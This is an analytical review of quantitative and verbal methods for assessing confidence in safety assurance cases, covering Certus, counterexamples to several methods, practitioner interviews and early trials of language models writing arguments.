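The limit on code inspection has dropped from "high" to "low". Much of the drop may come from the new scale, because if 0.5 was the neutral point on the old one, the old core of "high", 0.6 to 0.8, becomes 0.2 to 0.6. A reader who knew only the words would think Diemert had become far more doubtful about inspections.

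The Bayesian version of this argument gave 0.67, while Certus gives slight disbelief. This is mainly because of how they rate the claim that braking and torque are the only routes, for which nobody has provided evidence. The Bayesian method still gives that claim 0.80, because the only defeater seems unlikely, while the Certus rule allows at most "uncertain" without positive support. The inputs also differ, but even with the Bayesian inputs translated into the nearest Certus levels, the top claim would be "uncertain". Certus is more reasonable here, because a claim needs evidence even when the objections to it are weak.

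A drawback of the weighted rule is that it ignores any remaining doubt once belief in the claim about routes reaches "high". If belief in the other subclaim were "certain", belief in the top claim would be "certain" too, even though, according to Diemert, the top claim needs both subclaims to be true. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this by multiplying by the belief in the sideclaim.

Diemert also sets out a ten-step procedure for using Certus. The team decides what level the system needs for release before assessing the evidence, so that nobody can pick a threshold just below the result. In the example, the top claim must reach at least "very high", but it can't, because the limits on the two kinds of evidence keep the branch about requests from ever getting above "low". A company would want to know that before paying for a code inspection. Diemert suggests, as future work, a tool for finding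 the highest level an argument can reach.

### Live indicators and missing documents

Some assurance cases change after release, as new data come in or engineers update the software. Certus rules can therefore refer to an indicator, which is a measurement with categories such as "ok" and "warning". In the cruise-control example, an indicator counts reports from cars on the road in which the system may have interfered with other functions. More than ten reports trigger a warning, and the rule for the defeater is:

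```
D6220 is cases
    $events > warning -> vhigh,
    otherwise skep
```

With 11 reports, belief in the defeater is very high and the top claim becomes "very opposed". With eight, belief in the defeater is "skeptical" and the top claim returns to "uncertain". These values update automatically, which is useful when data arrive every day.

The rule also shows that a language for vague judgements can produce abrupt changes. One extra report can move the top claim three levels, while going from 11 reports to 500 changes nothing. The dissertation gives the counting period as 12 months in some places and 30 days in others, a large difference for a real fleet. A raw count also rises when the company sells more cars. A writer could use a rate and several thresholds instead, but Certus cannot determine the thresholds.

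Rules can also check whether a document is present. When engineers change the cruise-control software, they disconnect the old inspection report, and the rule sets belief in the inspection to "reject" until a new report arrives. Belief in the top claim falls from "low" to "skeptical" and then recovers. However, "reject" is supposed to mean that a claim is false, and a missing report only leaves the claim's truth unknown. If the rule used "uncertain" instead, rounding in FUSE would keep belief in the top claim at "low" whether or not the report existed.

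The check tests only whether the document is present, not what it contains. A report describing serious faults would restore belief as much as a clean one, unless someone reads it and changes the rule. Diemert leaves more detailed checks of evidence to future work.

### Checking the rules

Users write their own rules, so they can write bad ones, such as a rule that ignores a defeater. In 2025 Diemert and Weber described a static check, which examines the rules without running them. Before calculating any belief, Certus would confirm that every "cases" expression followed the twelve rules for defeaters. The two compared this to the checks a compiler makes before a program runs.

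The dissertation lists the same check as a possible extension, so users of the later version should not rely on it. Diemert tests only the built-in macros against the defeater rules and acknowledges that a custom rule could ignore a defeater. A strict check would also reject the default macro, because that macro ignores doubtful defeaters that nobody has resolved.

Diemert defined Certus formally in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The definition gives every valid expression a mathematical meaning, so anyone who reads a rule can work out exactly what it does. For simplicity, it represents the scale from −1 to +1 as the whole numbers from 0 to 100. It also specifies when Certus must report an error, for example if a rule refers to a node that doesn't exist or produces a set with two peaks.

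The Lean definition is valuable because it gives a rule a precise meaning, but it does not prove that the rule suits a particular argument. It also leaves out the macros, which the software translates into ordinary rules or calculates directly. Diemert suggests formally proving the macros' properties as further work.

Translating macros into ordinary rules is supposed to let users see how belief moves through the argument. But FUSE needs one case for every combination of levels, which is 81 cases for two supports and 59,049 for five. These are too many cases for users to read, and the formula for the average is much easier to understand.

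### The Socrates editor

Socrates is commercial software for writing and maintaining assurance cases, made by Critical Systems Labs, a safety engineering company in Vancouver. According to its marketing brochure, *Innovating Safely*, the company's customers work in fields such as aerospace, cars, defence and energy. Teams can edit an argument together in GSN, CAE, EA or the Friendly Argument Notation. They can also link claims to evidence and to clauses of industry standards, save versions, discuss problems and produce reports. The editor flags mistakes in the notation.

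The company advertises two methods for assessing confidence, Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory. Diemert identifies the first as the method of Hobbs and Lloyd with defeaters added, and the second as the method of Idmessaoud and colleagues. Certus is a third option, which Diemert describes as a prototype. The language is a separate, free library called certus-ts, which other editors can also use.

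Most users of Certus in Socrates would not need to write any code. Each node in the diagram has a coloured label with its level, and double-clicking it opens a window. There the user picks from a list, which contains the nine levels for a leaf and the macros for a parent claim. Choosing "Custom" opens a text editor, which shows the names of the nodes, indicators and documents that the rule can use.

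Large arguments have hundreds or thousands of nodes, so Socrates fills in any labels the user leaves blank and shows them in grey. By default, it sets evidence to "uncertain" and defeaters to "certain", and it calculates parent claims with the deductive version of FUSE. If someone drew the detector claim with its two subclaims and one defeater but assessed nothing, Socrates would label the claim "opposed", since (0 + 0 − 4) ÷ 2 is −2. This label is sensible because the defeater still needs attention.

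The default for parent claims, FUSE, is harder to defend. Diemert concedes that MIN would probably be more conservative, but thinks from experience that FUSE describes most steps better. In reading A, if a detector certainly works by day and certainly fails at night, the parent claim would be rated "uncertain" even though it is false. Users have to notice such steps and change the macro.

Diemert tried Certus on 14 fragments of published arguments, which had 110 steps in total. Diemert kept the default for 59 steps, chose a macro for 28, and wrote custom rules for the remaining 23. Many of the 59 steps had only one support, so the choice of macro made little difference there. No step needed MAX, which suggests that arguments resembling reading B were rare in this sample.

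Diemert is affiliated with both Critical Systems Labs and the University of Victoria, and the company could benefit commercially if Certus makes Socrates more attractive. Weber, who supervised the dissertation, lists only the university. A Canadian public research council funded the development of Certus, according to the *Certus* website. Diemert alone assessed the 14 fragments and carried out the case study of gVent, a prototype medical device, and acknowledges that confirmation bias could have affected both.

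### Do words avoid false precision?

The case for using words instead of numbers is strongest when someone has to report a result. Diemert gives the example of a company announcing that it is 88% confident its system will not harm anyone. The public could easily conclude that the system will harm someone 12 times in 100. The phrase "very high belief, with slight doubt remaining" does not encourage that mistake or imply that anyone could tell 88% from 87%.

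It is less clear that words make the assessment itself less subjective. Two assessors can both choose "high" while holding quite different beliefs, or hold nearly the same belief but choose neighbouring words with different scores. Diemert chose the boundaries between levels, and no data about engineers' judgements support them. Diemert acknowledges that the benefits of words for subjectivity and interpretation have not been tested with users.

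The fuzzy sets do little to help with this. When assessors use only the nine built-in levels and the macros, the results depend on the order of the levels and their scores, so nine plain labels would give the same results. The sets' shapes matter only when someone defines a new set or writes a rule that tests whether sets overlap.

FUSE also reintroduces precision through its scores, which treat the levels as equally spaced. Yager's formula instead places "uncertain", "low", "high", "very high" and "certain" at 0, 0.35, 0.65, 0.875 and 1. Averaging these values for "uncertain" and "certain" gives 0.5, on the border between "low" and "high", but FUSE returns "high". Graydon's objection to arithmetic on ranks also applies here.

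The same question arises about the rules. Diemert and Weber point out that Certus has no numerical weights, because "cases" expressions describe how each support matters. But someone still has to choose the conditions in those expressions. Suppose belief in the cruise-control system's branch about requests is very high and belief in the branch about routes is low. With the published condition of "at least high" for routes, belief in the top claim is low. Changing "high" to "low" in that condition makes it very high. No evidence determines which word is right, just as none determines whether a link weight should be 0.2 or 0.4.

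One advantage of Certus's rules over weights is that they make an assessor's judgement easier to challenge. A safety engineer can dispute a rule such as "Rely on this branch only if we have high belief that there are no other routes" without knowing any probability theory, whereas a link weight of 0.2 needs a separate explanation. An organisation that wants consistent results would still have to give several assessors the same argument and compare the levels and rules they choose.

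## Counterexamples and calculations that test the methods

Anyone who has a method's formulas can test its arithmetic, whereas comparing assessors takes time and volunteers. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested the arithmetic of twelve methods to see whether the methods' results were a fit basis for deciding that a safety-critical system can go into service.

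For each method, the critics first repeated the inventors' worked example to make sure they understood it. They then changed the example until the result became implausible, keeping the original formulas and, where they could, the original weights and inputs. This makes it harder to argue that the critics set the method up wrongly.

Graydon and Holloway reproduced ten examples and found counterexamples for nine methods. Of the other three methods, two had no repeatable worked example, and the example from Hobbs and Lloyd was a poor starting point for variations, so none of the three has passed a test. A counterexample shows that a method can't be trusted in every case, but not how often it goes wrong. Graydon and Holloway do not claim that the underlying theories of probability are mistaken.

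### One weak subclaim among many strong ones

Ayoub and colleagues' method gives each claim a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, and averages them over all the hazards. Graydon and Holloway extended its example to 21 hazards. Twenty have a formal proof with a belief of 0.8, and the last has two other items of evidence that together give a belief of 0.815. In one variant, somebody entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover, which makes one proof worthless and lowers its belief to 0.05. In another, operating experience shows that the last hazard occurs far more often than the claim allows, which lowers belief in that claim to 0.326.

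| Variant | Belief in the top claim | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence sound | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| One proof worthless | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Operating experience contradicts one claim | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

The top claim is that engineers have dealt with every identified hazard, so belief in it should be no higher than belief in its weakest support. Instead, the twenty good results hide the bad one. Six of the twelve methods can hide missing or contrary evidence in this way.

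In an example that applies a method from Duan and colleagues to an airport X-ray machine, two items of evidence about the software conflict. A proof supports the software with a belief of 0.95, and a failed test counts against it with a disbelief of 0.95. The combined belief in the software is 0.49. Adding a weak code inspection that finds nothing wrong raises it to 0.51, even though the test may have exposed a problem that no code inspection could reveal, such as a wrong compiler setting. Belief in the top claim is 0.91, because the original example treats the software and a timer interlock as alternatives. Graydon and Holloway warn that someone may use such a figure to justify not investigating the failed test.

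Multiplying beliefs causes the opposite problem. Graydon and Holloway applied Cyra and Górski's method to an imagined system with twenty hazards. The assessors are certain that four are under control, have very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about three. The method returns very low confidence in the system's safety. It returns the same result if the assessors are certain about nineteen hazards and have almost no evidence about the twentieth, so no threshold would let an assessor accept the first system and reject the second.

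This counterexample is less convincing than the others. If "very high" and "high" meant independent probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the chance that all twenty hazards were under control would be only about 1%. The low result would then be correct, even though the case seems well supported to the reader. Critics who judge results by plausibility rely on intuitions that can also be wrong, especially about long lists.

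### Splitting one hazard into ten

An analyst can describe the same dangerous states as one hazard or several, so the number of hazards on a list is partly the analyst's choice. Graydon and Holloway merged nineteen of the hazards in the version with the worthless proof into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that belief in the top claim fell from 0.765 to 0.079, and conclude that the method would accept the argument before the merge and reject it afterward.

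The figure of 0.079 is an arithmetic mistake. Three hazards remain, with beliefs of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, which average 0.555. Dividing their sum by 21, the old number of hazards, gives 0.079. At 0.555, belief is still far above uncertainty, so the argument would pass the rough test that Graydon and Holloway attribute to the method. Their objection still holds in a weaker form, because merely rewriting the list lowers belief by 0.21.

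Bloomfield and Rushby restate the problem with simpler numbers. Two subclaims have belief values of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If ten narrower subclaims, each at 95%, replace the first, the average rises to 90.9%.

They call this example contrived. In their view, a partitioned argument has natural divisions, and dividing it further changes belief in each part appropriately. For example, if engineers split a test campaign into ten smaller ones, each smaller campaign would justify less confidence than the original.

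That is true when the evidence is split, but in the counterexample only the claim is split, and the same evidence covers all ten parts. The whole hazard is under control only if every part is, so anyone who believes the claim about the whole at 95% must believe the claim about each part at 95% or more. To keep the average at 72.5%, belief in each part would have to fall to about 75%.

A better answer is to use the weights that Bloomfield and Rushby already allow. If the original hazard accounted for half of the total concern, its ten parts should share that half, with 5% each. The result is then 72.5% however finely someone divides the hazard. Equal weights make the result depend on how the list is worded. Graydon and Holloway noticed that whenever the inventors gave weights for an argument over hazards, they weighted every hazard equally, and that they offered no other guidance on choosing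 weights.

### When the important input barely counts

The argument in another counterexample, for a method from Zhao and colleagues, is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. It depends on the hazard list being complete. Graydon and Holloway changed only the belief in completeness:

| Belief that the hazard list is complete | Belief that the system is safe |
|---|---|
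| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

Changing the input from near certainty that the list is complete to almost complete distrust of it lowers confidence in the system by less than four percentage points. (Bloomfield and Rushby give the lowest input as 0.01%, but the NASA report uses 0.1%.) Nobody who thought the list was almost certainly incomplete would be 86% confident in the system.

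Bloomfield and Rushby agree, and say the problem comes from using one standard network for every argument. Their own rule multiplies by belief in the sideclaim, which gives 89.9% for the first row and 76.5% for the second. It would give 0.09% for the third, although they would reject that argument before calculating a figure. That 0.09% is a minimum, as are the rule's other results, and is hardly more sensible than 86% as an estimate.

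One counterexample tests a Bayesian-network method from SERENE, a 1990s project. It compares two imaginary systems that can each fail in four ways, with the same four frequencies and the same four severities. The worst failure is among the rarest in one system and the most frequent in the other, which makes the second system about a million times as risky. The method gives both the same safety rating because its network has separate nodes for frequency and severity, with no connection to represent the dependence between them.

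A checklist can give the wrong result even when the mathematics is simple. Nair and colleagues' method rates confidence in a hazard log based partly on whether a different person checked it, whether records show who attended the hazard workshops, and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two hopelessly incompetent engineers who work independently and attend every workshop. Their long record of mistakes counts as information on their competence, so every answer is "yes" and the method assigns the log very high confidence.

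### Rejecting an argument before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these arguments should never reach the calculation, because Assurance 2.0 puts the logical check first. Reviewers would notice a worthless proof or a contradicted claim and send the case back for repair.

This is a good answer to the extreme examples. A subclaim at 0.05 is not one that a careful reviewer would accept. But suppose that a parent claim needs twenty subclaims, and that nineteen have a belief value of 0.95 and one has 0.6:

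| Rule | All twenty at 0.95 | One of them at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Sum of doubts | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest value | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Bloomfield and Rushby let the assessors decide how high a belief value must be for a claim to count as true. If one team accepts claims above 0.5 and another requires 0.7, a claim valued at 0.6 passes only with the first team. That team can then report 0.93 for an argument that the second refuses to assess. The two teams reach these different results from the same evidence, and their reports may not state the threshold they used.

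Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the logical check can't pick out a subclaim that is "judged true but with less certainty than others", and they expect the calculation to reveal it. However, the average moves by less than two percentage points, which is too little to notice. The product, which they recommend as an additional check, falls by more than a third, but it was already so low that a reader would need both columns of the table to notice the drop. Printing the lowest leaf values next to the result for the top claim would show the problem immediately.

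The average may also be the wrong rule. If 0.6 is the chance that the weakest subclaim is true, the average does not apply, and belief in the parent claim can be at most 0.6. An assessor cannot learn what the expert meant by 0.6 from the fact that the logical check passed.

When Bloomfield and Rushby say that their method is "not susceptible" to the counterexamples, they are relying on reviewers to find the weak evidence first through a logical check, not on the arithmetic of Assurance 2.0. Reviewers could do the same check before using Ayoub and colleagues' method, which would then also avoid the worst examples.

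### How many hours an assessment would take

A method can also fail because it takes too long to use. Graydon and Holloway point out that Zhao and colleagues' method needs twelve network nodes and nine probabilities for every argument step, and that Nair and colleagues' method adds at least 51 diagram elements for every item of evidence. A large argument may have thousands of steps and items of evidence. None of the inventors had shown that their methods would be practical at that size.

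In June 2026, Diemert and Weber responded with a model that estimates the work by counting decisions. It represents an argument as a tree in which every claim has the same number of subclaims. They based the tree's size on six published cases, which average 370 nodes. The tree has 357 nodes, including 132 items of evidence, with ten levels of claims and a notional 1.72 subclaims per claim.

The "average case" assumes that software fills in most settings and the assessor works out the details for one argument step in five. In the "worst case", the assessor makes every possible decision by hand.

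| | Certus | Bayesian method | Dempster-Shafer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements per leaf | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Decisions, average case | 390 | 480 | 735 |
| Hours, average case | 13 | 14 | 26 |
| Hours spent on leaves | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Decisions, worst case | 10,141 | 971 | 1,716 |

The Bayesian method is the one from Hobbs and Lloyd, and the Dempster-Shafer method is the one from Idmessaoud and colleagues.

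The estimates in hours assume five minutes for each leaf judgement and 30 seconds for each decision about a step. Diemert and Weber chose these times by intuition, without timing any users, and describe the estimates as rough illustrations.

Most of the total comes from the five minutes per leaf, which account for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. The Dempster-Shafer method looks so slow because its users give each leaf both a decision and a level of confidence, and the model allows five minutes for each, as if the assessor read the same report twice. If one five-minute reading were enough for both, the total would be about 15 hours, and all three methods would be within about two hours of each other. If it took half an hour to read an average report, Certus and the Bayesian method would both need almost 70 hours, and the difference between them would be trivial, because somebody has to read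 the reports whichever method the team chooses.

The model favors Certus in one way by counting a custom rule as one 30-second decision per subclaim, so writing and checking a rule for two subclaims is assumed to take only a minute. The Bayesian method benefits from doubtful defaults. According to the paper, software would set the leakage to 1, but in a NoisyAND step this makes belief in every parent claim zero, so the intended value was presumably 0.

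The formulas also contain mistakes. Diemert and Weber count the claims in a tree with *n* subclaims per claim and *h* levels as:

n^h − 1

The usual formula for the number of claims is (n^h − 1) ÷ (n − 1), which gives the same answer only when *n* is 2. With 1.72 subclaims per claim, the tree has about 313 claims instead of 226. Correcting this adds roughly an hour to each method's average case, so it hardly affects the comparison.

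The worst case for Certus assumes that users write out every combination of the nine belief levels instead of using macros, which Diemert and Weber call "quite extreme". Their stated formula gives about 10,010 decisions and 93 hours, but they report 10,141 decisions and 270 hours. The higher decision count matches counting every leaf twice. Certus takes the longest by either estimate, since the other two methods need 18 and 34 hours.

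Diemert's May 2026 dissertation used the same model and stated settings but reported 24 hours for Certus in the average case, instead of 13. The formula supports 13. However, because small errors can nearly double one method's total, the model is not a safe basis for ranking methods that may differ by an hour. The model is more useful for showing that better default settings can save only a few hours, because most of the work is in judging the evidence.

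### Does belief survive a long argument?

Diemert also tested how belief changes as arguments get deeper or wider. One set of arguments had one to five levels of claims, and another had a single step with one to five supports. In each test, every leaf had the same value, either 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 or the Certus levels that Diemert treats as comparable. The analysis covered three Certus macros and ten configurations of the Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer methods. These are some of the results for one step with five supports:

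| Rule | All supports at 0.9 or "very high" | All supports at 0.5 or "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| Certus: MIN, MAX or FUSE | Very high | Uncertain |
| NoisyAND, full weights | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| NoisyOR, full weights | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| NoisyAND, weights of 1/5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| NoisyOR, weights of 1/5 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

When every leaf was at 0.5, the decision score from one Dempster-Shafer rule for hybrid arguments stayed at 0.5, but the confidence score fell from 1 to 0.06 as the number of supports rose to five. Diemert concludes that the Certus macros carry belief faithfully from the evidence to the top claim, while the other methods can weaken or strengthen it in ways users might not expect.

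The Certus result was inevitable, since the minimum, maximum and average of five equal values are all that same value. But if a parent claim needs five independent subclaims, each with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all five are true is 0.59, and a macro that still returns "very high" does not account for the five ways to be wrong. The value should stay the same if somebody has merely redrawn one hazard as five, but not if there are five separate hazards, and the test arguments look identical in both situations.

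A harder test uses unequal inputs. On the Certus scale, the two subclaims at 95% and 50% would be roughly "very high" and "uncertain", with scores of 3 and 0. FUSE, the default macro in Socrates, averages these to 1.5 and rounds down to "low". If someone splits the first subclaim into ten, each scored 3, the average becomes 30 ÷ 11, or about 2.7, and the result is "high". FUSE is therefore open to the same objection about splitting hazards that Diemert designed the test to examine.

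In the detector example, one false subclaim lowered the FUSE result to "uncertain". A false subclaim has less effect in a longer list. With nineteen subclaims at "very high" and one at "reject", the average is 53 ÷ 20, or 2.65, so FUSE gives "high" for the parent, while MIN gives "reject".

### Whether the macros notice a change

The sensitivity analysis in Diemert's dissertation checks whether belief in a parent claim moves in the right direction when something below it changes. Diemert ran three versions of each of the three macros through every combination of the nine belief levels. The tests included weakening a supporting claim, adding a defeater, making a defeater more credible and resolving one or more defeaters. All nine versions passed all eight criteria, with some stated exceptions, such as MIN responding only when the lowest value changes.

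These tests are useful because they cover defeaters and can catch programming errors. But the tested argument steps had only two supporting claims and at most two defeaters. With eight or more supporting claims and no defeaters, moving one claim all the way from "reject" to "certain" changes the result of FUSE in the right direction but by at most one level, which may be too little to matter.

Diemert acknowledges that the analysis covers only single steps, and that the effect of a leaf might not reach the top of a longer argument. For example, suppose each step has two supports and uses FUSE, and every leaf is "very high" except one that is "reject". The claim directly above the rejected leaf is "uncertain". The next claim up, which also has a "very high" support, is "low", and the one above that is "high", so a manager who looks only at the top would see a well-supported system.

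The tests also exclude rules that users write. Diemert argues that these rules behave as their writers intend, so a sensitivity test would show only what the writer intended. That is reasonable as a description of the language, but passing the tests then gives no assurance about the roughly one-fifth of steps in the dissertation's sample that needed custom rules.

### Can the language express real arguments?

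That sample comes from the expressivity analysis, which tried Certus on 14 argument fragments. Eight fragments came from published cases that other researchers had selected for a different purpose, which reduced the risk of choosing easy examples. Diemert picked the other six from a case for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. The fragments had 5 to 23 nodes each and covered subjects such as collision avoidance for drones, infusion pumps and underwater robots.

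Diemert gave each leaf of the argument a level of belief after a quick reading, chose a rule for every step, and checked the results against intuition. Diemert was able to express every step as a rule. Custom rules often limited how much belief a type of evidence could justify, or relied on one branch only if belief in another was high enough. In the drone example, field tests can justify at most "high" belief that a positioning sensor works on the aircraft, because the argument does not show that the tests were adequate.

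Success was almost guaranteed here too, because a user can always list every combination of the nine levels and choose a result for each. Certus can therefore express any rule that turns some of these levels into another. The trial shows that the rules Diemert wanted were usually short, but not that another engineer would want the same rules or that the results were right. The workload model's assumption that one step in five needs detailed attention comes partly from the same choices.

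### What calculation can establish

Calculation is good at finding faults. It can show that a result breaks the laws of probability, that rewording a hazard changes the result, or that an important input barely affects it. The same checks found errors in the critics' own tables and in the workload model. Calculation can also show which inputs deserve more attention, even when nobody knows their exact values.

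Passing such tests is much weaker evidence about a method than failing them. A consistent formula can still be applied to poor judgements, and Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for the figures that the methods need. Defenders could answer that an imperfect calculation is better than none, but Graydon and Holloway warn that readers may trust a number more than an equally unsupported verbal judgement. Defenders could also argue that a method may work well on ordinary arguments despite failing on unusual ones. Graydon and Holloway accept that this is possible, but say that establishing it would require studies of typical analysts assessing typical arguments.

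Two proposed tests are whether different people get similar results from the same argument, and whether different but acceptable arguments about the same system lead to similar results. Passing them would not be enough, since a method that always reported "medium confidence" would pass both and be useless. The most demanding test is to compare past belief values with what later happened. Among 100 claims that a method rated at 0.93, about 7 should turn out to be false. If the right value was 0.60, about 40 would be false, which would be an obvious difference. This comparison is hard to make because accidents are rare, most safety arguments are confidential, and it can take years of use to find out whether a claim about a very low failure rate was true.

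## Studies of the people and language models that write and judge cases

People supply the inputs to every calculation of belief and decide whether to trust the result. Companies rarely publish their assurance cases, which contain trade secrets and admissions of risk, so researchers mostly have to learn about current practice by asking practitioners. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) asked 19 of them how they work in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*

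### Interviews with 19 practitioners

Diemert invited 29 professional contacts to take part. Of the 25 who replied, four did not meet the study's criteria and two others were never interviewed. The 19 interviewees had worked in assurance for an average of 16 years. Thirteen were in North America, and automotive was the most common industry. Sixteen had reviewed assurance cases and 14 had written them. Ten also answered a second set of questions by email.

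Two analysts separately tagged each passage of the transcripts with the topics it covered. They agreed on 58% of the detailed tags before discussing them and 97% afterwards. By the 11th interview, 90% of all the topics had come up, so more interviews with similar people would probably have added little. As Diemert acknowledges, a sample drawn from one person's contacts cannot show how common each opinion is in the profession.

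The interviewees relied mostly on methods without numbers:

| Method | Participants who had used it |
|---|---|
| Peer review | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists, often taken from standards | 9 |
| Examining every argument step in turn | 5 |
| Separate confidence arguments | 3 |
| Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer theory, Assurance 2.0 | At most 2 each |

The figure for defeaters may be unusually high, because many of the contacts may share Diemert's interest in Eliminative Argumentation. One interviewee said that a search for doubts had found about 25 problems nobody had seen before. This sounds very much like Hobbs's account of BlackBerry QNX and may describe the same project, so it should not count as a second success. Users of defeaters also complained that they did not know when to stop looking for doubts, and some worried that leaving resolved doubts in the diagram would attract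 unfair criticism from readers unfamiliar with the method.

Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods. However, hardly any of them had tried one:

| Experience of quantitative methods | Negative | Positive | No opinion or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used one on a real system | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Knew of them but had not used one | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Did not know of them | 1 | 0 | 2 |
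| Unclear | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The negative opinions therefore mostly reflect the methods' reputation. They could still be right, since an engineer can reject a method after reading about it, and two users are far too few to show that the opinions are wrong. Some of the reasons match the faults that Graydon and Holloway found by calculation. One interviewee said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people used to trusting numbers in engineering may not look at the argument behind this one. Another did not want to have to defend 86% confidence to a regulator.

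The one favourable comment was that experts find it easier to react to a calculated value than to produce their own. That is plausible, but an expert who starts from a calculated 0.86 may stay too close to it.

Support for assessment in general was much stronger. Seventeen interviewees said it had helped real projects, and 16 thought it should be mandatory or recommended. But the study counted ordinary peer review as an assessment method, so the interviewees were largely endorsing peer review. Their answers also concern usefulness rather than accuracy, and a method can be useful for communication even if its results are wrong. Fourteen interviewees had used assessment results to communicate with managers and others, while only six had used them to support a decision to deploy a system.

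### Why practitioners avoid formal assessment

The interviewees named an average of four or five barriers each. These were the most common:

| Barrier | Participants who named it |
|---|---|
| More work | 13 |
| Too little guidance | 12 |
| Results are hard to interpret | 10 |
| Judgements are subjective | 9 |
| No way to know whether the result is trustworthy | 9 |
| Methods are immature | 8 |
| Poor safety culture | 7 |
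| Organisations do not use assurance cases at all | 6 |

The complaint about work concerns both budgets and methods that need several numbers for every node. In Diemert and Weber's workload model, though, most of the time goes on judging the evidence, which a careful reviewer has to do anyway. Guidance may be easier to improve. Interviewees said that standards require a case without explaining how to assess confidence in it, that nobody tells them which method suits which problem, and that the mathematics takes a long time to learn. Safety culture is also a barrier, and a simpler method would not help organisations that would rather not hear about problems they would then have to fix.

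In 2008, engineers at Swedish car companies told Törner and Öhman that they feared the extra work of preparing safety cases. Nair and colleagues surveyed 52 practitioners in 2012 and found that they had trouble judging how well evidence supports a claim. In a 2016 survey by Doss and Kelly, 90% of participants thought it important to re-evaluate a case regularly. Cheng and colleagues interviewed nine experts in 2018, who listed managing uncertainty and confidence among their difficulties.

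Structured notations have become more common among practitioners, but quantitative assessment methods have evidently not come into common use with them. Practitioners in the 2012 survey rarely used structured notations, whereas 52% of the participants in a 2022 survey by Almendra and colleagues used GSN, as did 15 of Diemert's 19 interviewees. The samples differ too much to measure the growth precisely.

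### Asking the same person twice

One interviewee said, "I put some numbers, and you put totally different numbers," and asked whom to trust. An experiment by Cyra and Górski suggests that even a single assessor's numbers can be inconsistent with each other.

The participants were 31 final-year master's students in information technology who had attended a two-hour lecture on structured arguments. Each student received five small arguments, all of the same kind, with ten different sets of verdicts on the premises of each. For each set, the student judged the conclusion using the two verbal scales for decision and confidence. This made 50 judgements per student, ten of which were repeated later to check consistency.

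The main purpose was to find out what numbers the words stand for. The best-fitting levels were not evenly spaced. For example, the step from "high" to "very high" confidence differed in size from the step from "very high" to "for sure". Certus uses different words, but this result gives reason to doubt the equal spacing in its FUSE macro until someone does a similar test with engineers.

The repeated questions produced the more worrying result. Each figure in the table is a root-mean-square difference, a type of average that gives large differences extra weight. A value of 1 is the distance between neighbouring levels on a scale.

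| Kind of argument | Student's two answers: confidence | Student's two answers: decision | Student and formula: confidence | Student and formula: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Complementary | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Necessary and sufficient | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

When students answered the same question twice, their confidence typically changed by nearly a whole level, or almost 0.2 on an evenly spaced scale. A student who considered a conclusion fully acceptable might give it a belief of 0.6 the first time and 0.8 the second, with no new evidence. If engineers are similarly variable, a rise from 0.82 to 0.87 in one person's assessment means very little. Engineers may be more consistent because they know their subject, but they also have to judge the evidence, which the students did not.

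Cyra and Górski conclude that their formulas did as well as the data allowed, because the formulas differed from the students' answers about as much as each student's two answers differed from each other. This standard is too low because both of a student's answers contain random error. If the errors are independent, the gap between the two answers should be about 1.4 times the gap between one answer and the student's settled opinion. For alternative arguments, a formula that always matched the settled opinion would miss a student's answer by about 0.73 levels of confidence, while the actual formula missed by 1.06. The remaining error must come from faults in the formula or from differences between students.

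The test also favoured the formulas in two ways. Cyra and Górski fitted the spacing of the levels to the same answers that they then used to measure accuracy. They also kept only 24 of the 31 questionnaires. Some of the others were incomplete, one student had cheated, and some had answers that seemed illogical, such as high confidence in a conclusion whose premises the student had been told to reject. Excluding illogical answers makes the test less realistic, because real assessors also make illogical judgements.

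According to Diemert, Wang and colleagues later developed a way to set the parameters of similar formulas by asking experts to assess simple argument fragments. This is better than guessing the parameters, but it makes the formula match the experts' opinions. If the experts all rely too much on test reports, the formula will also give test reports too much weight.

Evidence about agreement between different assessors is much scarcer. Diemert found relatively few empirical studies of assurance cases of any kind. The interviews and the five earlier studies collected descriptions and opinions. They did not have several people assign values to the same case, and they included no controlled experiment on bias or on how well readers understand an argument.

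Such an experiment could be small. Researchers could plant flaws in a realistic case, give it to twenty engineers, and tell half of them that the system has already run safely for 30 years, as people said of the Nimrod aircraft. The spread of the engineers' belief values would show how much they agree. The number of flaws they found would show how well they understood the argument, and the difference between the two halves would show how strongly a good reputation biases them.

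### Language models as authors

Language models could save some of the labour that practitioners complain about, and researchers first tested them on writing arguments. Sivakumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the top claim and descriptions of the system and the available evidence, then compared its argument with one that people had written. According to Diemert, GPT-4 showed a moderate ability to do the task. Odu and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o a formal template to fill in. The arguments were "relatively good", but some lacked relationships that the template required.

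A missing relationship can badly distort a belief calculation. Suppose a model writes the pedestrian detector's argument and omits the link from the night-time subclaim to its parent. The parent then appears to depend only on daytime performance, and belief in it rises from at most 0.7 to 0.9. Chen and colleagues check generated arguments with formal proofs, which can catch invalid steps but not false premises.

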